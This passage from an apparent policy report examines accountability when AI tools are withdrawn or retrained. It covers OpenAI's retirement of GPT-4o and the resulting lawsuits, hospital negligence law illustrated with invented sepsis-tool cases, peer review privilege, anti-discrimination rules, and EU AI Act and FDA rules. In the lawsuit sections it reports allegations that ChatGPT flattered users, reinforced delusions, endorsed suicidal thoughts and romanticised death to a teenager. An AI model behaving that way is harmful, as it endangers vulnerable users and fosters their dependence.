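OpenAI was unusually well placed to test whether withdrawing GPT-4o increased suicidal planning among its users, because it already gives different versions to different users in A/B tests. It could have withdrawn the model from a randomly chosen half of its remaining users a month before the rest and compared how often people in each half showed signs of such planning. If these users were at average risk, each group of 50,000 would include about 75 people showing these signs a week, and a rise to about 110 in one group would be hard to attribute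 to chance. The comparison would miss anyone who stopped using ChatGPT altogether. Keeping the model for the other half would have been hard to defend if OpenAI had thought it an immediate danger, but the company had just given everyone two weeks' notice, which suggests it did not.

### Who decides inside OpenAI

In its posts, OpenAI attributes all these decisions to "we". It doesn't identify which executive approved the April update, restored GPT-4o or set its retirement date.

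In October 2025, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members study fields such as psychology and children's use of technology. The council advises on healthy use of AI, but OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions, so the council can't block an update or keep a model in service. It was formed after OpenAI released the flattering update and first removed GPT-4o. It was in place by the final retirement, but OpenAI didn't mention consulting it in the announcement. The clinicians who helped with the October retraining were also advisers.

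The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, has more power. Since 2024 it has been able to delay a model's release until OpenAI deals with the committee's safety concerns. In October 2025, during a corporate restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release.

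The committee can stop a dangerous launch, but nothing OpenAI has published appears to require its approval for retiring a model, or a plan for the people who depend on that model. The April update might not have reached the committee either, because the company regarded it as minor. Users who lose a model, or who receive a worse version of it, still have no body inside the company to appeal to.

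### The lawsuits in late 2026

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them together. Microsoft is also a defendant. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without testing enough for these dangers. Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the cases, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1, there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

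No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. OpenAI has failed to stop a separate suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*), but letting a case continue does not establish that its claims are true.

Much of OpenAI's liability depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be strictly liable, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". Courts have typically treated software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But in 2025 a federal judge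 in Florida allowed a mother's product claims against Character.AI, another chatbot company, because they concerned specific design features. The judge was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, though her ruling doesn't bind the court in San Francisco.

Whether ChatGPT is a product also affects how the plaintiffs can use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence. California law generally prevents plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, so that companies aren't punished for fixing things. The state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs could point to the October 2025 retraining as evidence that a safer design was possible. Otherwise they might need other evidence, which is difficult to get for a language model because even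 its developers can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer.

One of the newest cases concerns events after OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT and retired GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's complaint alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. GPT-4o had been gone from ChatGPT for more than a month. If the allegations are true, retiring that model did not remove the danger. The complaint also shows that the family expects more of a chatbot than recognising distress, calming the conversation and directing people to help, which are the focus of OpenAI's published account of the retraining.

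State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. Consumer protection laws usually cover both products and services, so these cases may not depend on that distinction, which the parties in San Francisco dispute.

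All these suits concern harm from using ChatGPT. A user whose condition worsened because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o would probably struggle to show that the company broke a legal duty, since it never promised to keep the model or act as a therapist. The threat of damages therefore gives OpenAI a reason to remove a risky model quickly, but little reason to look after the people who relied on it.

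## What US law requires of a hospital that keeps, retrains or removes a tool

A hospital owes its patients a duty of care whether it keeps a risk model, retrains it or switches it off. But no general US statute specifies when a private hospital must do any of these things. If a patient is harmed, the main question is usually whether the hospital was negligent, and each state has its own negligence law.

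### What a patient has to prove

Someone who sues a hospital or clinician for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached that duty by taking too little care, and harmed her as a result. She must show that each of these is more likely than not.

Medical malpractice is negligence in professional care. Courts traditionally judged care by what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would have done, which they determined from customary practice. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, contrasts this with the test in a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, an influential summary that courts can choose to adopt. The restatement's standard is the care that similar providers regard as competent, and customary practice may fall short of that. Under this test, a hospital could not defend its failure to monitor a risk model just by showing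 that other hospitals don't monitor theirs.

Doctors cannot simply blame the software. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, they must apply the standard of care independently, whatever the algorithm recommends. Courts have let malpractice claims proceed against clinicians who relied on an intake form that failed to ask for a complete history, and relying on a faulty risk score is similar.

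A hospital can be vicariously liable for the negligence of its employees, and sometimes of doctors who work there without being employees. If a nurse carelessly ignores a sepsis alert, the patient's family can sue the hospital even if its managers did nothing wrong. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. It has a well-established duty to provide safe equipment and train staff to use it, and *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* argues that poor vetting or implementation of an algorithm could breach that duty.

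Pennsylvania's Supreme Court set out the hospital's own duties in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). Among other duties, the hospital must maintain safe and adequate equipment, and adopt and enforce adequate policies for patient care. The family must also show that the hospital knew or should have known about the danger. Some other states define these duties more narrowly.

An AI committee normally has no legal existence separate from the hospital, so a family would sue the hospital. The committee's decision is evidence of what the hospital knew and what it chose to do. If the committee received a report on missed sepsis cases in January, the hospital will struggle to argue that it was unaware of the problem in February. The family's lawyers can question committee members under oath, subject to any privilege.

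Before that, the court may have to decide whether the claim is for malpractice, because choosing which software a hospital runs could count as medical judgement or as ordinary management. Many states give malpractice claimants less time to sue, require an expert's statement at the start or cap some damages, so the classification can determine whether a family finds a lawyer willing to take the case.

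### Two patients and one sepsis tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, then drops the checks nurses did by hand at the start of each shift. In January, the AI committee receives a monitoring report. On the medical ward, the tool warns staff about 60% of sepsis cases before they suspect sepsis. On the surgical ward, it does so for only 15%, because many patients have unusual vital signs after an operation. The committee keeps the tool on both wards.

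In February, Ruth develops sepsis on the surgical ward, and the tool gives no alert. Her chart shows that her pulse and temperature at the 7 p.m. shift change would have failed the old manual check, but staff don't recognise the sepsis until 2 a.m., and she dies.

In March, the committee turns the tool off on both wards and brings back the hand checks. In April, Tom passes his check on the medical ward at 7 p.m. and becomes septic an hour later. Staff notice in the middle of the night, and he also dies.

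Ruth's family has a good argument that the hospital was careless, because the committee knew that the tool missed most cases on her ward and could have restored the hand checks in January. Tom's family can argue that the committee should have removed the tool only from the surgical ward. The hospital will answer that it gave Tom the same care as many hospitals that have never owned such a tool.

That answer may weaken over time. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using AI once it is accurate or standard in their field. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* warns that a health system could be liable both for failing to adopt a tool that improves care and for adopting one it lacks the expertise to vet. The idea has an old precedent in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932),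 in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tugs had none. Tom's family would still need good evidence that the tool improved care, which hospitals seldom have.

### Why Tom's case is harder to prove

Both families have to show that the patient would probably have lived if the committee had decided differently. This depends on whether a warning would have come, whether staff would have acted on it in time, and whether earlier treatment would have worked. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the chances that staff would act in time and that treatment would work are the same for both patients.

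| | Ruth | Tom | Tom, if a silent score had crossed the alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning would have come | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Staff would have acted in time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Earlier treatment would have worked | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| The patient would have lived | 59% | 35% | 59% |

Ruth's family can point to vital signs in her chart that would have failed the hand check. Tom's family can cite only the tool's average performance, because nobody calculated his score after the tool was switched off. Juries don't multiply probabilities like this, but the hospital's expert witness would make the same point by saying that the tool missed four cases in ten and might have missed Tom's.

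The last column supposes that the hospital had left the tool running in the background, storing its scores without showing them to staff. If Tom's score crossed the threshold at 8:15 p.m., his case on causation would be as strong as Ruth's. If it never did, his family would have no case about the removal.

Some states let a family recover damages for a lost chance of survival even when the chance was below one half. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts approved damages in proportion to the chance lost. On the figures above, Tom's family might recover roughly a third of the full amount in such a state. Michigan's malpractice statute bars such claims unless the lost opportunity was greater than 50%.

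Mello raises the problem that, if clinicians do better with an AI tool than without it, a patient whom the tool failed might have suffered the same harm under human care alone. The hospital could try this defence against Ruth's family, but her chart refutes it. Evidence that clinicians do better with the tool would favour Tom's family, because its removal left him with less effective care.

### Records that would decide each case

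In Ruth's case, the important records are the January report, the date committee members received it, their reasons for keeping the tool, and the order that ended the hand checks. Her chart and the tool's stored scores would show what staff could have known that evening.

Tom's family would need the committee's reasons for removing the tool from both wards and any discussion of keeping it on one. Past response times would show how quickly nurses acted on alerts. If there was no silent score, an expert could run the retired model on Tom's records, but only if someone had saved the right version with the hospital's settings. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports Mello's advice that hospitals document exactly which model version and software they use. In her slides, she also recommends documenting the model's inputs and outputs, and staff's reasons for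 accepting or rejecting its recommendations.

After removing a tool, a hospital could keep it running silently, generating scores that nobody uses for care. These scores would let the committee learn whether the removal was harming patients, but they would also give families the evidence they need to sue. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise switching the tool off completely. Courts can penalise a hospital for destroying relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but negligence law rarely requires it to create such scores. A state could remove the incentive to switch the tool off by requiring hospitals to keep generating these scores for some months after a removal, where technically possible.

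### If the committee retrains the tool instead

Suppose the committee had retrained the tool in January, and the new version caught more sepsis on the surgical ward but missed a patient the old one would have flagged. Her family could have both versions run on her records, so they could show what would have happened otherwise much more easily than Tom's family could.

The family would still have to prove that retraining the tool was careless. Using a new version that helps many patients isn't negligent just because it does worse for one. The family would have a stronger case if the hospital had skipped testing, or had seen poor results for patients like her and used the new version anyway.

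A hospital may also be liable if it fails to update and maintain a model. But if it retrains a vendor's model on its own patients' data, it takes on more responsibility for the model's design. The vendor will argue that it did not supply the version that caused the harm, and product liability law often protects a manufacturer whose product someone else has substantially changed. The hospital should therefore agree in the contract who tests a retrained version and who pays if it fails.

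### Whether the family can see the minutes

Almost every state has a peer review law that keeps certain hospital committees' records out of lawsuits. Legislators wanted doctors to be able to criticise a colleague's work without having their words read out in court. The laws differ in which committees they cover, and courts don't appear to have settled whether they cover a committee that reviews AI tools.

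Michigan's law protects information collected for people or committees that a hospital assigns to review professional practices to reduce illness and deaths and improve care. An AI committee that investigates missed cases of sepsis could qualify. A committee that compares products and advises on purchases looks more like ordinary management. Many AI committees do both, so a judge might have to ask why the committee obtained each document.

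Peer review privilege doesn't cover a patient's own medical record. It usually doesn't cover facts that exist outside the committee's files either, such as the date IT staff switched off the alerts. Michigan gives hospitals more protection than some states do. Its Supreme Court held in *Krusac v. Covenant Medical Center* (2015) that the privilege covered even objective facts in an incident report written for peer review.

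A federal law, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, also protects safety reports that hospitals send to a patient safety organization, a body that collects them from many providers to look for common problems. The Act generally keeps these reports, and the analysis behind them, confidential and out of lawsuits. It does not cover medical records or information that a hospital keeps separately for another purpose. An analysis of Ruth's death prepared for a patient safety organization could be confidential, but the tool's routine monthly figures probably would not be.

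Immunity from damages is separate from the privilege that protects documents. The federal Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 gives immunity to people who take part in certain reviews of a physician's competence or conduct. Removing software is not such a review, so the Act probably does not protect an AI committee. State laws may protect individual members who act without malice. This would usually matter little to families, because they can still sue the hospital for its own negligence and that of its staff.

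Secrecy could weaken accountability a good deal. The hospital's directors can still see the minutes, but families who don't receive an explanation can't judge it. A hospital might also send damaging performance figures through a protected committee to make them harder to obtain.

Defenders of the privilege can reply that members would say less, or write less down, if they expected a lawyer to read the records. A nurse who admits that she ignored alerts needs to know that the admission won't end her career. This is a good reason to protect what staff say about their own and one another's mistakes, but a much weaker reason to conceal a model's sensitivity on each ward, since fear of disclosure doesn't affect software.

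Under current law, a hospital can publish the date of each removal, the main reasons and the replacement checks, and keep performance figures as ordinary operating records, while leaving interviews about an individual's errors in the peer review file. Florida's voters went further in 2004 by giving patients a constitutional right to records of adverse medical incidents, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the federal patient safety law did not override it. That right would help a family investigate a death like Tom's, but it might not cover minutes about a removal that nobody had yet linked to an injury.

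### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers tools with or without automation, according to the law firm Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so it applies to paper risk scores as well as machine learning.

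Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans hospitals from discriminating through these tools. It also gives them an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use protected characteristics as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. A sepsis model that uses age would come under this duty, and the hospital might respond by testing it on older patients, retraining it, restricting it or removing it.

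When HHS issued the rule, it said that in assessing a hospital's efforts it could consider the hospital's size and resources, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. It could also consider whether the hospital had customised the tool, which matters to a committee that retrains a model. The American Medical Association opposed the proposed provision, calling it a "sweeping liability proposal" in its principles on AI.

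The duty remains in force, but its future scope is uncertain. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule concerning gender identity. The rest of the rule, including section 92.210, still applies (Federal Register, 2026).

In a second change that may matter more, HHS ended disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act on July 23, 2026. Title VI bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and a policy has a disparate impact when it unintentionally harms one group more than another. HHS said it would still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. HHS did not explain in its announcement what the change means for Section 1557, but that section takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital would have a good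 argument that the same limit applies.

The cost-based score that underrated Black patients' illness could escape a ban on intentional discrimination, because it did not use race as an input and nobody showed that the hospital meant to discriminate. A committee that learned of the bias and kept the score would look worse, but under the usual test for intentional discrimination, knowing that a policy harms a group is not enough to prove that the hospital chose it because of that harm.

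The duties to find and correct biased tools apply only to tools in use. Once a hospital removes a tool, patients who lost its protection would have to rely on the general ban on discrimination. If the removal mainly hurt disabled patients, for example, they could argue that the hospital had discriminated in its care.

A claim under Section 1557 might let the family see minutes that a state malpractice court would keep secret, because federal courts have often refused to recognise a peer review privilege in discrimination cases under federal law. However, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) that people who sue under this law cannot recover damages for emotional distress.

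### Accreditation guidance as a standard of care

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, companies and researchers. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the guidance calls for a governance group to oversee AI tools throughout their life cycle. The group should include leaders, clinicians and specialists in IT, safety, compliance and privacy, and the hospital's governing board should receive reports on AI activities and adverse events.

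The reporting requirement would strengthen accountability, because a governing board can replace executives and pay for manual checks. A committee that reports only to IT managers, as Michigan Medicine's mainly does, may never have to explain a removal to anyone with that power. Under the guidance, hospitals should also monitor quality and tell patients about AI that affects their care. It would be natural to extend this to telling patients when a hospital removes such a tool.

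*New guidance on responsible use of AI* says the guidelines "will plausibly affect liability". One precedent is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider accreditation standards as evidence of how a careful hospital should behave. Ruth's family could use the new guidance in the same way to argue that a careful hospital acts on a bad monitoring report.

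Such evidence would not settle the case, because the hospital could reply that the guidance is recent and voluntary, or that few hospitals can afford to follow all of it. Many small hospitals lack the data specialists to test a model on each ward. Those replies would be weaker if accreditors made the guidance compulsory or most hospitals adopted it. Guidance that focuses on tools in use may help Ruth's family more than Tom's, unless it also covers what a hospital should do for patients after removing one.

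### What vendor contracts change

A contract between a hospital and a vendor can determine who ultimately pays for an injury. In an indemnification clause, one side promises to cover some or all of the other's legal costs and damages. A hospital with little bargaining power might have to indemnify a vendor for errors in software it cannot inspect.

Mello advises hospitals to negotiate for indemnification, proof that the developer carries enough insurance, information that helps them monitor the tool, and terms of use without disclaimers. Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that she thought hospitals were in a strong bargaining position because many vendors wanted to sell to them. A large university hospital can probably use that advantage better than a small rural one.

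These agreements can also make it harder for patients, who never signed them, to sue. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, warns that the parties may blame one another and may already have agreed to shift the liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

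A contract should also cover removal. The hospital needs the right to pause a tool immediately without a financial penalty, to receive notice before the vendor changes it, and to have the retired version preserved. Without that version, neither Tom's family nor the hospital could check what the tool would have done.

### Who should pay: the rival proposals

In October 2026 the AMA proposed a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. The following month, the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products'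 limitations and performance. If an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors.

The proposal would tie liability to control, which matters most when a required tool relies on an outdated diagnosis that the doctor can't check. But if "used as intended" also protected doctors who followed obviously wrong recommendations, they would have less reason to question them, and patients would lose a safeguard.

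Hospitals generally support making developers and vendors monitor performance, because outsiders find it hard to spot flaws in an opaque system. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, doesn't want the FDA to impose monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Bettelheim also quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, as arguing that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

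A more radical option is joint strict liability, which would make the doctor, the maker and the hospital all liable for an injury caused by an AI tool, without proof that any of them was careless. The patient could collect the full amount from any one of them, and they would divide the cost afterwards. David Vladeck, a law professor, proposed something similar in 2014 for the companies behind a driverless car. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* discusses the related idea of changing the standard of proof so that everyone involved shares the cost of an injury.

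This would spare Ruth's family an argument over whether the model, the committee or the nurse was at fault. It would also give the committee and the nurse a reason to share information about errors. The objections are that a careful doctor could have to pay for a defect she could not have found, and that hospitals might avoid useful tools because they would have to pay for every injury.

*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* also considers no-fault compensation, funded by fees on those involved, such as a charge for each patient an algorithm affects. Florida already has such a fund for certain birth injuries. These funds can pay more people sooner, but disputes over who qualifies for Florida's fund have led to duplicate lawsuits.

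None of these proposals would help Tom much, because no tool was in use when he became ill. The AMA's proposal concerns injuries from AI products, joint strict liability would apply to a tool in use, and a compensation fund for people injured by algorithms would probably exclude him too. If the law made it easier to sue a hospital for keeping a tool but not for removing one, a committee could reduce the hospital's legal risk by removing a model that saves more patients than it harms. Under a fairer rule, liability would depend on whether the hospital had compared the risks of keeping and removing the tool and arranged a reasonable substitute.

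Mello expects that, under current law, an opaque model that performs poorly may draw fewer lawsuits than a better one that people can understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. A committee that chose tools only to avoid lawsuits might therefore keep the worse one. There are too few cases to test this prediction. According to Mello's slides, few negligent injuries of any kind lead to claims, and there was little evidence of claims over software.

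### Whom people blame

Jurors' reactions also affect what a hospital's lawyers advise. Researchers study these reactions with vignettes, short invented cases whose details vary between participants.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had consulted the hospital's routine AI system. The four versions of the story varied whether the system recommended a standard or non-standard dose and whether the doctor accepted its advice. The researchers recruited three samples online, including one of German physicians and one of German laypeople. As the title indicates, following the advice can reduce the liability that people assign to the doctor.

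Experiments on radiology support the same conclusion. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

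The way a hospital organises the work may also affect how jurors judge its doctors. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read a CT scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, than against one who read it both before and after. This is a relative increase, not a difference of 50 percentage points. Reading every scan twice takes time, and a hospital that did so only to influence jurors might make other patients wait.

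Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that people hold a hospital more responsible, and are more likely to take legal action, when an adverse event there involves AI than when it involves only a human doctor. The reaction was weaker when people learned that doctors worked interactively with the AI. Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, suggests that people doubt an AI can diagnose their particular situation.

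These percentages don't predict verdicts, because the participants read a vignette and didn't hear experts disagree at a trial or deliberate with other jurors. But if real patients react the same way, a hospital would attract less blame after it removed an AI tool, even if more of its patients were dying. The experiments also don't test how people respond to a removal. Researchers could tell half the participants that the hospital had switched off a warning tool a month before the patient died, tell the other half that it had never had one, and compare how harshly each group judged the hospital.

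### No ruling on a removal

No US court appears to have decided whether a hospital was negligent in removing an AI tool. Unreported settlements may exist, and a family that never knew about a tool is unlikely to sue over its removal.

Tom's lawyers would have to argue from older cases about other safeguards. In *Erie Railroad Co. v. Stewart* (1930), a train hit a truck at a crossing where the railroad had chosen to keep a watchman, who gave no timely warning. A federal appeals court held that the railroad could be liable to a passenger who knew about the watchman and relied on him, even if the law did not require one. Tom did not know the sepsis tool existed, so his lawyers would have to persuade a court that his nurses' reliance on it was enough.

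## Rules on suspending and retraining: the European Union and the FDA

A negligence suit begins after a patient is harmed, and much of it concerns whose job it was to prevent the harm. The EU's AI Act and the medical device laws of the EU and the United States settle some of this in advance, including who must monitor a system, who must stop it and who may retrain it. The American rules, which the FDA enforces, fall mostly on developers. The AI Act also puts duties on hospitals, though the main ones will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

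### Which medical systems are high-risk in the EU

A system must count as AI for the EU's AI Act to cover it. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, not every software application or automated decision-making system does. Separate Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some uses of long-established methods such as logistic regression. If a European hospital used a tool of that kind, such as the first Epic Sepsis Model, the Act might not cover it, even if device law did.

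Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Article 6* of the Act sets out two ways for a system to qualify. One is to be a medical device, or a safety component of a device, that a notified body must check before sale. Notified bodies are organisations that governments authorise to certify products. A table from EU guidance, reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, puts all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III in this group, along with some in class I. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or above, so a sepsis alert that a company sells to hospitals would normally be high-risk.

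A system also counts as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for health care services. A developer can avoid this label by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's health, so few tools that score patients could qualify for this exception. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT would usually fall outside both groups, because its developer does not offer it for a medical purpose.

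### When the duties start

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for easing the burden. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to July 27.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
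|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

A transitional rule generally exempts systems already on the market on the starting date until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a later deadline. The exemption would give a developer that has been putting off retraining a weak model another reason to wait.

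In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, which would have exempted them from most of these rules (LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025)). The July 2026 compromise kept them where they were, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, which duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include human oversight and the developer's duty to correct faults, but not the hospital's duty to suspend.

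### Oversight, correction and suspension

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to notice when a system behaves oddly, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A surgical robot is in a safe state when it has stopped moving, but a stopped warning system gives no warnings, so stopping it is safe only if somebody else is checking the patients.

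If a developer has reason to think its system breaches the Act, *Article 20* requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate, and to tell the hospitals using it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system out of use in hospitals that already have it. If the system also presents a risk to health, the developer must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

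Article 26 requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Families often take longer than that to sue, so a hospital that keeps the logs for only six months could lose important evidence before they do.

If the hospital has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and must "suspend the use of that system". "Risk" here means a danger greater than is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so a few false alarms would not trigger the duty. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies, which run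 many of Europe's hospitals.

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that retrains a commercial model also takes on the developer's duties if the retraining is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A committee that orders local retraining could therefore have to arrange a new assessment before staff use the retrained model.

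### Incident reports and the right to an explanation

*Article 73* of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, this requirement covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Developers report deaths and injuries under the medical device regulation, which has similar deadlines. The hospital must inform the developer of a serious incident "immediately", which means within 24 hours under draft guidance (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

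Both laws forbid a developer from altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation before informing the authorities. If a company retrained its model soon after a death without keeping the old version, it could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

A patient may also have a right to an explanation. *Article 86* gives this right to people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output, if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, so a patient whom emergency triage software ranked too low could invoke it, but one whose sepsis a device missed probably could not. A system no longer produces output to explain once the hospital has removed it.

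*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the right. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it is hard to see how a patient could use the right before then.

### Systems that a hospital builds for itself

Hospitals sometimes build their own AI because commercial products don't fit the way their staff work. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) recommends involving clinicians, managers, data scientists and employee representatives from the start. Patients had a smaller part in the paper's own project. Its organisers treated the professionals at their workshops as potential patients too, and got feedback from two patient organisations.

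The EU's device regulation exempts in-house devices from outside review by a notified body, but the hospital must meet the general safety requirements, publish a declaration, keep the device within its own organisation, and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs as well. It must also review experience from clinical use and take any necessary corrective action. If a suitable commercial product appears, the hospital may have to give up its own tool, even if staff depend on it.

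Hogan Lovells and Mondaq both report that EU guidance excludes in-house devices from the high-risk category under the AI Act's device route because no notified body is involved. The Act's duties to suspend and correct therefore do not apply unless the device's use is listed in Annex III. The same committee may then build the model, monitor it and decide whether to remove it, with no outside company or certifier to dispute its decisions.

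### What a developer may retrain without asking the FDA again

In the United States, a developer that wants to change an authorised device must usually apply to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model often could. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance, under what it calls a predetermined change control plan. The process has six steps:

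1. The developer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as refitting the model to newer data or making it work with another brand of scanner. The device must keep its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing each new version and telling users about it. The protocol sets the results that a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.
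4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and can refuse it.
5. The developer later retrains the model and tests it. If the new version passes, the developer may release it without another application. If it fails, the developer may not release it under the plan.
6. For a change outside the plan, the developer goes back to the ordinary rules.

The FDA decides once. After that, the developer's own staff decide whether each version has passed, and hospitals have no vote. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the developer planned at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

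An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software uses AI to guide people who are not ultrasound specialists as they take pictures of the heart. In one of the studies behind the decision, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used it, and cardiologists judged the quality of their pictures. The FDA later singled out the device for its plan for future changes. The agency's regulation for this type of device requires a protocol that states how such changes will be tested, what will be measured and what results count as a pass.

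How well a plan protects patients depends on which test results count as passing. Suppose a sepsis model is retrained and tested on 1,000 patients with sepsis, 100 of them on dialysis.

| Cases caught | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients not on dialysis | 540 of 900 (60%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Patients on dialysis | 60 of 100 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| All patients | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 675 of 1,000 (67.5%) |

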